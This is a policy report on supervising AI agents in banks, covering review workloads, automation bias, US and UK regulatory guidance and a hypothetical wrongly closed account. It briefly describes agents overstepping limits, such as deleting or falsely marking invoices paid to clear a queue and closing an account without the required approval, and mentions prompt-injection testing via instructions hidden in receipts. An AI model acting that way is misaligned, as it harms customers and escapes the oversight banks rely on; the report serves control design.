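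A bank that instructs an agent as it would an employee may be relying on judgment that the agent lacks. If a manager asks an employee to clear the unmatched invoices by Friday, the employee knows not to delete them. An agent might delete them or mark them all as paid, because either would empty the queue and the manager didn't state the conditions that any employee would have assumed.

The comparison with employees is also misleading about when to review an agent. An annual review usually suffices for an employee, whose abilities change slowly. The final report warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A developer can connect a new tool in an afternoon, and the bank should review the agent when that happens rather than wait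 for an annual review.

A bank also can't discipline an agent in any useful sense. An employee who might lose her job has a reason to stop and ask when she is unsure, while an agent asks only if its model, instructions or surrounding software make it. And if 50 copies of the agent share a faulty instruction, all 50 will make the same mistake, which would be unlikely in a department of 50 people.

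Banks would probably lose little by dropping the phrase. The Financial Stability Board's draft separately recommended giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs, and a bank can keep these controls without describing its agents as employees.

### Fifty hours of review a day

Human approval takes more staff time as agents succeed and are given more work. Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and its triggers send 5% of them to people for approval. At six minutes each, these 500 reviews take 50 hours, a full day's work for seven or eight people.

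If 1% of the escalated actions are bad, the reviewers see five a day. They catch 80%, so they stop four and approve one. Over 250 working days, 250 bad actions go ahead with an employee's approval on file. The approval may make these actions harder to correct, because a customer who complains will hear that someone has already checked.

The other 9,500 actions go ahead without review. If about one in 1,000 is wrong, they add roughly ten bad actions a day, so 11 of the day's 15 bad actions get through. The table compares the bank's possible responses.

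| | Reviews a day | Hours | Bad actions stopped | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 500 | 50 | 4 | 11 |
| Double the time for each review, which raises the catch rate to 95% | 500 | 100 | 4.75 | 10.25 |
| Double the number of reviews by adding random cases | 1,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| Use better triggers, which find ten of the 15 bad actions in 250 cases | 250 | 25 | 8 | 7 |

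Spending twice as much on reviewers hardly helps, because most errors never reach them. Better triggers halve the work and stop twice as many bad actions. The last row is hypothetical, though, and a bank can't just choose to have triggers that good. It has to learn from its own errors which actions are likely to go wrong, so it has to find the errors in cases nobody reviewed.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

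The 80% catch rate in this example may be generous because of automation bias. Some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 scans. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right, and even the most experienced got only about 45%. If the bank's reviewers caught 45% of the five bad actions they see each day, they would approve about three.

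Training people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a small 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had recently completed a course on using AI that covered its weaknesses. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

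A more accurate agent can make its reviewers less accurate. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each with the help of AI. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. Screening applicants is fairly similar to reviewing loan recommendations, so a bank that improves its agent and keeps the same reviewers can't assume that the combination is safer.

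People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Bad actions are just as rare among the bank's escalated cases, and they become rarer as the agent improves.

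None of these experiments involved bank staff. A payments reviewer can phone the supplier to check whether an account number is genuine, while a radiologist has only the image. Reviewing a payment also takes minutes, compared with seconds to look for a tool in a picture. The 80% figure could be right for a check with a definite answer but far too high for a judgment about whether a client's story is plausible, so a bank has to measure how its own reviewers perform.

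### Finding approval without scrutiny

In its draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board defined meaningful oversight as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A reviewer who must clear 80 cases a day has little incentive to reject one, since a rejection takes longer. The Board suggested performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. It also told banks to investigate when reviewers always approve an agent's recommendations (rubber-stamping) or override them so often that the agent must be working badly.

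Approval rates alone are a weak test of whether reviewers are paying attention. If 1% of escalated actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and an inattentive one approves 100%. A batch of 100 actions has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no errors, in which case both reviewers approve everything.

A bank can tell them apart by planting cases it knows are wrong. For example, it might change the account number on a copy of a real invoice and block the payment so no money can leave. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted cases, her catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. Pooling the whole team's results would give a more precise figure. Planted cases also make errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

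The bank should tell reviewers that it plants cases with errors, and it should vary the errors. If every planted case has a wrong account number, reviewers will learn to check account numbers and stop reading the rest. The bank should also check how long reviewers spent on each case and which documents they opened, because someone who approves a 30-page file in nine seconds hasn't reviewed it, even if the agent was right.

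### Fewer approvals, and AI that monitors AI

These results favour asking people to approve fewer, better-chosen actions. The FSB's draft partly supported this for agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB considered real-time human monitoring increasingly impractical as agents spread, because an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them.

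If each of the bank's 10,000 daily actions takes 200 steps, there are two million steps to check. At five seconds a step, that is nearly 2,800 hours of reading a day, which supports the FSB's concern. People can feasibly approve the final action in some cases, but no bank will have them read every step.

The draft mentioned two other forms of oversight. With a "human in command", people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set its boundaries, but do not approve individual decisions. With "AI in the loop", software monitors the agents and alerts people to problems, such as an agent drifting from its usual behaviour. GFMA also argued that AI can support a firm's control functions.

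In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for financial firms, welcomed the draft's recognition that not adopting AI can create risks. According to PYMNTS, the final report kept this point and mentions a reduced ability to detect and manage cyber threats as one such risk. The same reasoning applies to approvals. If a bank requires so many that the agent saves no time, it may go back to a more error-prone manual process.

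AI monitoring also has weaknesses. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems, and hostile text in an invoice could mislead both. The people who receive the alerts can also grow careless with them, so automation bias may move from the agent to the monitor. Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

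The strongest objection is that reviewers who see only 250 unusual cases a day may forget what an ordinary one looks like, and that new staff may never learn. They would then find it hard to recognise a bad action that resembles a normal one, or to do the work when the agent stops. According to DIGIT, the final report includes workforce deskilling among the risks of AI.

The bank in the example would notice this first when it used its kill switch. If handling an action by hand takes six minutes, 10,000 actions would take 1,000 hours, which is a seven-hour day for about 143 people. A review team of five could handle 350 in that day. Even if all five still knew the job perfectly, most of the work would have to wait, so the bank should decide beforehand which payments are urgent and who else can help.

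The International Capital Market Association (ICMA, 2026) suggested making workforce planning a separate sound practice, with continuous training for employees. The final report still has 12 practices, and none is devoted to workforce planning, although the one on adaptability covers staff capabilities more generally. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves how to keep the knowledge they may need.

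The bank could use some of the time that better triggers save to keep staff practising the job they may have to take back. In the example, 250 well-chosen reviews take 25 hours. Staff could also handle 100 randomly chosen ordinary cases each day without seeing the agent's answer, which would take another ten hours. The total would be 35 hours, compared with the original 50.

The random cases would also give the bank some evidence about the bad actions its triggers miss. With better triggers, about five bad actions remain among the 9,750 that nobody reviews. A sample of 100 a day would find roughly one a month. That is too few to protect customers directly, but each one could reveal a type of error that needs a new trigger.

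A bank can therefore reasonably require fewer approvals for actions it can easily reverse. Where a mistake would be large or permanent, an approval step that catches only half of the errors may still be worth having, as long as the bank has other safeguards and doesn't treat approval as proof that the action was right.

The arrangement should also allow oversight to be tightened again. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommended defining triggers for moving between forms of oversight, and limiting an AI system to lower-risk work until concerns about it abate. The supplier agent's owner could decide, for example, that if reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors in a month, the agent may pay only established suppliers until the rate recovers.

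## United States: model risk guidance that leaves agents out

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary, so a US bank also has to know what its own supervisors expect of an agent. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They exclude generative and agentic AI models in a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Where the guidance doesn't apply, they leave the choice of controls to each bank, whose existing practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance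 and controls".

SR 26-2 can cover one part of an AI agent and exclude the others. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Suppose a US bank's disputes agent has three parts: a fraud score, a language model that plans the steps, and a fixed rule that blocks refunds above $100. The guidance covers the fraud score but excludes the language model, because it is generative AI, and the refund rule, because simple rule-based software uses no such theory. The bank could therefore follow the guidance and test only the fraud score.

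SR 26-2 isn't binding even on the models it covers, so leaving agents out changes less than it might seem. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), confirms that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

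### The duties that remain

Banking law contains no general exemption for agents. For the disputes agent, the bank still has at least four kinds of duty:

- It must operate safely and soundly, which includes having internal controls suited to its size and risks. An agent with no limit on its refunds would be hard to defend even if it had never made a mistake.
- It has to oversee its suppliers. Under guidance that the three agencies issued in 2023, a bank should investigate a supplier before signing, agree suitable contract terms, monitor the service and plan how to leave.
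- It must follow consumer law on disputed payments, misleading statements and credit refusals (covered in the section on lending).
- It must comply with sanctions and report suspicious activity, whether an employee or an agent handles the case.

Examiners already ask about AI under these duties. In June, people familiar with the examinations told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had kill switches, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, all three agencies were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they approve and audit agents' actions, and how they would shut agents down, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).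 Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies did not confirm them.

How strictly the agencies will enforce these duties is less certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the agencies to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

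### The planned request and the Treasury's framework

In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC mentioned the plan again in its spring risk report, according to Orrick (2026). There is no clear evidence that the agencies have issued the request.

The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. In it, the agency mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation", FedScoop reports. The answers could affect how examiners treat pilots, but the request is mainly about technology risks such as cyberattacks.

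The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, offers more detail but is voluntary. It adapts a general National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for financial firms. It contains 230 control objectives, and how many apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI.

Hsu and colleagues object that NIST's general framework sets no metric or threshold, so a firm can follow it without showing that an agent is reliable. A list of control objectives can have the same weakness. For example, a bank might record that an employee reviews every refund without measuring how many errors she catches.

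### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, addresses agents directly. It is a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the framework also covers quite simple systems.

The OCC groups 16 topics under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, and describes four risk tiers. Tier 1 is for uses with significant autonomy and possible effects on customers or finances. Tier 4 is for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The disputes agent reads customers' records, so it probably wouldn't qualify for Tier 4 even if it only drafted letters.

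The tiers depend more on what a system can do than on how advanced it is. In an example from the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The OCC mentions least privilege, rate limits, kill switches and tested fallbacks as possible controls but doesn't assign a fixed set to each tier.

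The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State supervisors issued their own framework in September, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

### Why validating a model does not validate an agent

To validate a fraud-scoring model under SR 26-2, a bank examines its design, compares its estimates with what later happened and keeps monitoring it. These methods work because the model produces a number that the bank can check. An agent may issue a refund, so the bank also has to know whether the agent had permission to do so, which other accounts its login could reach and whether anyone could have stopped the payment. The bank can't find this out by testing the language model alone.

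The agencies recognise part of this problem for ordinary models. Under SR 26-2, even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider more analysis and review its controls. Steptoe argues similarly that an agent's risk can change materially when it gains authority or access, even if the model stays the same.

| Change to the disputes agent | What could go wrong |
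|---|---|
| New tool: it can update customers' phone numbers | A fraudster receives the security codes for someone else's account |
| Wider credentials: its login also reaches business accounts | It applies consumer refund rules to companies with different terms |
| Altered instructions: it should settle disputes "at first contact" | It asks for less evidence and pays more false claims |
| Supplier's update: a new language model replaces the old one | It interprets shops' replies differently, so earlier test results may no longer hold |

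### Adding one tool

Customers often mention a new phone number during a dispute, and an agent with the phone-number tool could update it and save them a second call. The tool is risky because many banks send security codes by text message, and whoever controls the number may be able to reset the password and move money.

Suppose the agent handles 5,000 cases a day and a fraudster deceives it in one case in 10,000, or once every two days. With the $100 refund limit, these frauds cost at most about $18,000 a year. If each deception instead lets the fraudster empty an account holding $6,000, the annual cost is about $1.1 million, 60 times as much, even though the agent is no easier to fool. Fraudsters would probably also try more often.

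The OCC's framework suggests that a bank reassess an agent after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For this change, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. The agent's owner revises its list of permitted actions and reassesses its risk before developers connect the tool.
2. Security staff use the agent's credential to try to change other details, such as a customer's name or PIN. The bank's systems should refuse.
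3. Testers pose as customers and hide instructions in uploaded receipts, to see whether they can make the agent change a number.
4. Fraud staff test the whole sequence, from the new number to the security code to a transfer. The bank might stop it by alerting the old number and waiting 48 hours before sending codes to the new one.
5. Developers replay old disputes, because an extra tool can change how the agent handles cases that don't need it.
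6. Operations staff rehearse a shutdown in which they find every number the agent has changed and restore the wrong ones.

The owner, the fraud and compliance teams, and a tester who didn't build the agent should then approve the change. The new action should start in a supervised pilot, with an employee confirming each new number. Refunds can continue as before if the replayed disputes show no decline. The bank doesn't need to validate the fraud score again if its inputs and use haven't changed.

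### When the supplier makes the change

Polsinelli, a law firm, warns that a bank's supplier can switch models or introduce agents under a contract that predates them, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. The bank may not know which company runs the model. If it buys dispute software from a company that rents a language model from another, the bank has no contract with the model's provider. The OCC still holds the bank accountable for how it uses the software, the National Law Review reports.

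Polsinelli recommends contract terms that require notice of material changes. Notice won't help much if the supplier withdraws the old model the next day, so the bank should also ask to keep the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier refuses, the bank needs to be able to reduce the agent's authority on the day of the change, for example by having staff approve all refunds until the tests are complete.

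Full retesting after every update would be expensive. A bank with 140 agents on a model that changes four times a year would have to run 560 sets of tests a year, more than two each working day. The bank could instead replay past cases automatically for every agent and reserve the full tests for agents that take consequential actions. An agent that only summarises internal policies can wait longer for retesting than one that changes phone numbers.

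### Agent Reliability Profiles

A bank could keep track of this testing with the standard profile that Hsu and colleagues propose for each agent (introduced in the section on Singapore's runtime checks). They circulated their draft on these Agent Reliability Profiles in September 2026, with the non-profit MLCommons as sponsor. They write the scope of a Profile as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here D is the agent as deployed, T its level of autonomy (from T0 to T4), O its setting, A⁺ and A⁻ the types of action it may and may not take, and C its controls. The Profile also records the evidence, the pass-or-fail conditions, an expiry date and the changes that would invalidate it.

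An agent's level of autonomy depends partly on how employees behave. If they must approve each important action, the agent is at T2. But if the logs show that they approve everything without thinking, the agent moves to T3, regardless of the bank's policy.

A Profile has no overall score. An agent that fails an essential safety condition can't get one, even if its average performance is high. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each receive a level for the quality of the evidence: Level 1 for the bank's own assertions, Level 2 for its own tests and Level 3 for independent tests. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

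L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose an outside assessor has verified which actions the disputes agent can take (Level 3), and the bank has tested the agent's autonomy and setting (Level 2 for each) but only documented its controls (Level 1). The headline is the lowest of the four, Level 1, so that a bank can't use one impressive test to distract from an untested kill switch.

The draft's classification of actions could lead a bank to retest the new phone-number tool too lightly. The draft has 12 classes of action, and it treats the class that includes updates to customer records as reversible. But changing a phone number can give someone access to the account, so it is closer to altering permissions, which the draft treats as irreversible. The bank will choose the right class only if someone asks what else depends on the phone number.

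A Profile also doesn't assess fairness, so a lending agent with a good Profile could still discriminate. No bank appears to have published results from using a Profile. Hsu and colleagues consider the first three levels practical today, but say comparing agents across banks in a shared test environment needs more research.

### Waiting for rules, or guessing

There is a good case for delaying detailed rules. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion but accepts that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it left room for responsible innovation. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly, and banks might keep following them after better controls became available.

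The complaint is that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents, and the bank has to guess which answer will satisfy them. Hsu and colleagues describe a "vacuum in terms of supervisory expectations". They warn that regulators may impose crude restrictions that also block useful agents if an agent causes serious harm before a shared framework exists. They have their own framework to promote, but the warning is plausible.

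The OCC's November framework addresses part of the complaint by showing national banks what examiners may ask, but it doesn't define an adequate answer. One bank might have an employee confirm every new phone number, while another relies on the 48-hour wait. Neither would know before an examination whether its choice was acceptable. The uncertainty is probably worse for small banks, which have fewer specialists and less power to demand information from suppliers.

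The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe methods, but a weaker one for leaving the required results unclear. The agencies could expect every agent that takes consequential actions to have a named owner, limits it can't alter and a tested way to stop it, without specifying the technology. They could also publish anonymised examples of controls that examiners accepted or rejected, which would be far easier to update than a rule.

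## United Kingdom: live testing with the regulator, and the practice it describes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, applies its existing rules to AI and doesn't propose new ones. Since October 2025 it has also run AI Live Testing, in which a few selected firms test their AI on real customers with the FCA's support before they launch it. US banks, by contrast, often have to guess which controls their examiners will accept.

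### What AI Live Testing offers

Applicants to the FCA's AI Live Testing need a mature proof of concept that is close to launch (FCA, *AI Live Testing now open for applications*, 2026). Firms still experimenting can use the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power and synthetic data (FCA, *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*).

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
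| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Banks | Monzo, NatWest, Santander | Barclays, UBS |
| Other firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Scottish Widows (part of Lloyds), Snorkl | Aereve, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows |

When the FCA (2026) announced the second group, it said the firms were testing investment support, credit score information, "agentic payments", and checks on money laundering and customers' identities. The announcement doesn't show which firms are testing which uses, how much the payment agents may spend or who approves the payments.

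Customers' main protection is that the FCA's ordinary rules still apply. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the tests take place in a controlled live market, and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, helps firms with risk management and live monitoring. The FCA's announcement sets no common limit on the number of customers or the size of a loss. A sensible limit would depend on the product, since an agent that explains credit scores can do less damage than one that sends payments.

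The second group's tests finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The announcement includes no pass mark, so after testing, each bank will still have to decide whether its results justify a launch. The FCA has not yet published results for individual firms. When it does, they may look better than an ordinary bank could expect, because the FCA chose firms that were ready to launch and their staff knew the regulator was watching.

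Firms that take part get neither approval of their product nor an exemption from the rules. The FCA (2025) did offer "regulatory comfort" in its original proposal. In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a banking summit that it won't "come after you every time something goes wrong", only when a failure is egregious (City AM, *FCA launches ‘safe space’ for AI*). That may reassure a bank about fines, but a customer harmed by the test can still complain and seek compensation.

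### The Mills Review's five roles

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes an AI system's autonomy by the role it leaves for a person. The last column of the table applies his scale to a hypothetical agent that investigates bank accounts for signs of money laundering.

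| The person's role | Mills's example | The account investigation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI summarises product terms on request | Summarises a customer's transactions when an investigator asks |
| Collaborator | The AI compares savings products as the user refines the search | Works through the evidence with the investigator |
| Consultant | The AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | Leads the investigation and asks for guidance |
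| Approver | The AI prepares a transfer for approval | Prepares to close the account, and the investigator authorises it |
| Observer | The AI carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them | Closes accounts by itself, and the investigator monitors the results |

The consultant role is ambiguous. In his executive summary, Mills says the AI recommends and the person decides, but he later describes a system that carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary. On Han's scale, the first system only recommends, while the second may be acting. So a bank that labelled its agent "consultant" would still need to list what the agent is allowed to do.

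Even at the most autonomous end of the scale, a person monitors the outcomes. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit well with current UK regulation or public attitudes.

Several of his seven recommendations concern agents. He wants the FCA to monitor the move to more autonomous systems and adapt its rules, lay the foundations for "agentic finance", and expand the AI Lab that runs AI Live Testing. He also wants it to use AI to spot problems that affect several firms. Suppose a supplier's update causes agents to close 30 extra accounts at each of five banks. Each bank might dismiss its 30 as normal variation, but the FCA could see that all 150 closures had the same cause.

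The recommendations don't bind the FCA, but it is already working on six of the seven, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, actions and accountability. It also expects firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. For example, if an agent tried to close 3,000 accounts in an hour and a speed limit stopped it at ten, the bank would have avoided most of the harm, but other banks using the same model would want to know about the failure.

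### Good practice, and the weaknesses the FCA found

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab. The paper has 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA plans to update it as the technology changes. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) treats the paper as a guide to what supervisors are likely to examine.

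The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Others had no formal process for testing and approving AI, which left gaps in their records. The Paypers adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

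The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their business areas from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They need to know enough to challenge technical specialists, but they don't have to understand every technical detail. Compliance, risk and audit staff should also have the expertise and authority to intervene.

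The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, with defined triggers for escalation. It also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person to prevent bad outcomes. If investigators reject 12 of every 100 account closures that an agent proposes, for example, their review is useful, but the bank should also find out why the agent keeps proposing closures that they reject.

### A register of agents

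To know who owns each agent and what it can reach, a bank needs a central list. Mondaq recommends that firms map where they use AI, including AI inside suppliers' products. For agents, the map could be a register with an entry like this one for the account investigation agent:

| Field | Entry | What the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigate suspected money laundering in personal accounts | Whether someone has given the agent another job |
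| Owner | Priya, head of retail banking | Who answers for it, and whether she still works there |
| Authority | Request documents alone; freeze or close an account only with an investigator's approval | Whether a particular closure was allowed |
| Access | Read transactions and submit closure requests | Whether its login permits more than its authority |
| Model | The supplier and version | Which agents an update affects |
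| Stop procedure | Who can suspend it, and when they last tested this | Whether someone can stop it at night |

The register is useful only if it matches the agents that are running. A bank can check this by comparing it with the list of active software logins. If there are 164 agent logins but only 140 registered agents, the bank has to explain the difference, which could include agents with two logins, retired agents whose access still works and agents that nobody registered. The bank should also test the "access" field by using the agent's login, because whoever filled in the form may have described what the agent was supposed to reach rather than what it can reach.

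Registers will matter more as agents spread. *AI In Financial Services* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part.

The FCA addressed agents more directly on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It expects firms to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create and how firms would control them in real time and under stress, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from customers' own agents. A bank can use a register to show how much autonomy it has authorised, but it needs tests to show that its controls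 work.

### One wrongly closed account

Owen organises a holiday for 14 friends. Each sends him £650, and he transfers the £9,100 to the owner of a villa in Portugal. To the bank's AI agent, he looks like a money mule passing on criminals' money. The agent is instructed to get an investigator's approval before closing an account, but its login lets it close accounts without that approval. At 11 p.m. on Friday, it closes Owen's. His car insurance payment fails, the insurer cancels his policy, and a replacement costs him £140 more.

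Under the Senior Managers Regime, UK banks give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Priya's covers retail banking, which includes this agent, though the executive in charge of preventing money laundering may share responsibility. For the FCA to hold Priya personally liable for a breach by the bank, it would have to show that:

1. the bank broke one of its regulatory requirements,
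2. Priya was responsible for managing the activity in which this happened, and
3. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The bank may have breached the Consumer Duty. TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI* explains that the Duty requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. One wrongly closed account doesn't prove a breach, because the Duty requires reasonable conduct rather than perfection. The FCA would have a stronger case if the bank's testers had seen the agent mistake group holidays for money laundering and the bank had launched it anyway.

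Priya's personal liability depends on what she knew and did. If monthly reports showed wrong closures rising from three to 40 and she took no action, she would struggle to defend herself. She would have a better defence if she had required the bank's systems to block unapproved closures and checked that they did, but a developer had later removed the block without telling her. The FCA can fine senior managers or ban them from such roles. She can't avoid responsibility just because a supplier built the agent.

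None of this gets Owen his account back. His complaint is against the bank, and he doesn't have to show that Priya did anything wrong. If he opened the account on or after 28 April 2026, the bank must normally give him 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing it. For most older accounts, the minimum is two months' notice. Exceptions apply, including for some suspected crimes, but the bank would need better grounds than its agent's suspicion. The bank may also be unable to tell him everything, because revealing a money-laundering report can be an offence.

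The bank usually has eight weeks to answer a complaint, or 15 business days if the complaint concerns its duties under the payment services rules. If Owen is unhappy with the answer, he normally has six months to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable. It can tell the bank to reopen the account, repay the £140 and compensate him for distress. If Owen accepts its final decision, the bank has to comply.

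Reopening the account may not be enough. Banks share warnings about suspected mules through databases such as the one run by Cifas, a fraud prevention body, where a warning can stay for up to six years. If the agent's finding led to a warning about Owen, other banks may refuse him accounts until his bank removes it.

He can't sue the bank for breaking the Consumer Duty, but he may have a claim for breach of contract. If the closure was a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, UK data protection law also lets him contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

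### What counts as reasonable supervision

The existing rules handle Owen's case fairly well. He has a remedy and Priya has a duty, whether or not the bank's software counts as an "agent". Mills found that no firm wanted to change how the regime holds senior managers accountable, though many were considering how to comply as they automate more of their work.

In its response, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asks for clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some of its members would like non-binding examples, while others want the FCA to clarify the rules only where there is evidence of a problem.

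The October paper provides examples, which is more than US agencies have done, but Priya can't tell from it whether her arrangement is good enough. If her agent proposes 600 closures a week and she has 30 hours of investigators' time, they could spend three minutes approving each closure. Or they could spend 12 minutes on each of the 150 most doubtful cases, while the bank sends the other 450 customers a notice with an easy way to object before the closure takes effect.

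The second arrangement might protect customers better, because three minutes may be too short to recognise a group holiday. But if one of the 450 closures is wrong, Priya will have to explain why nobody approved it. Under the first arrangement, she can point to an investigator's approval. An executive who fears personal liability may therefore choose the first arrangement because it looks safer, and end up with the box-ticking that the FCA criticises.

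This is a good argument for more specific guidance but a weaker one for a new rulebook. A rule that required a person to approve every closure would push all banks towards the three-minute check. The FCA could help more if its evaluation of AI Live Testing included investigators' workloads, the share of errors they caught and the limits at which firms stopped their agents. Priya could then compare her arrangement with those other firms had tried on real customers, including arrangements that failed.
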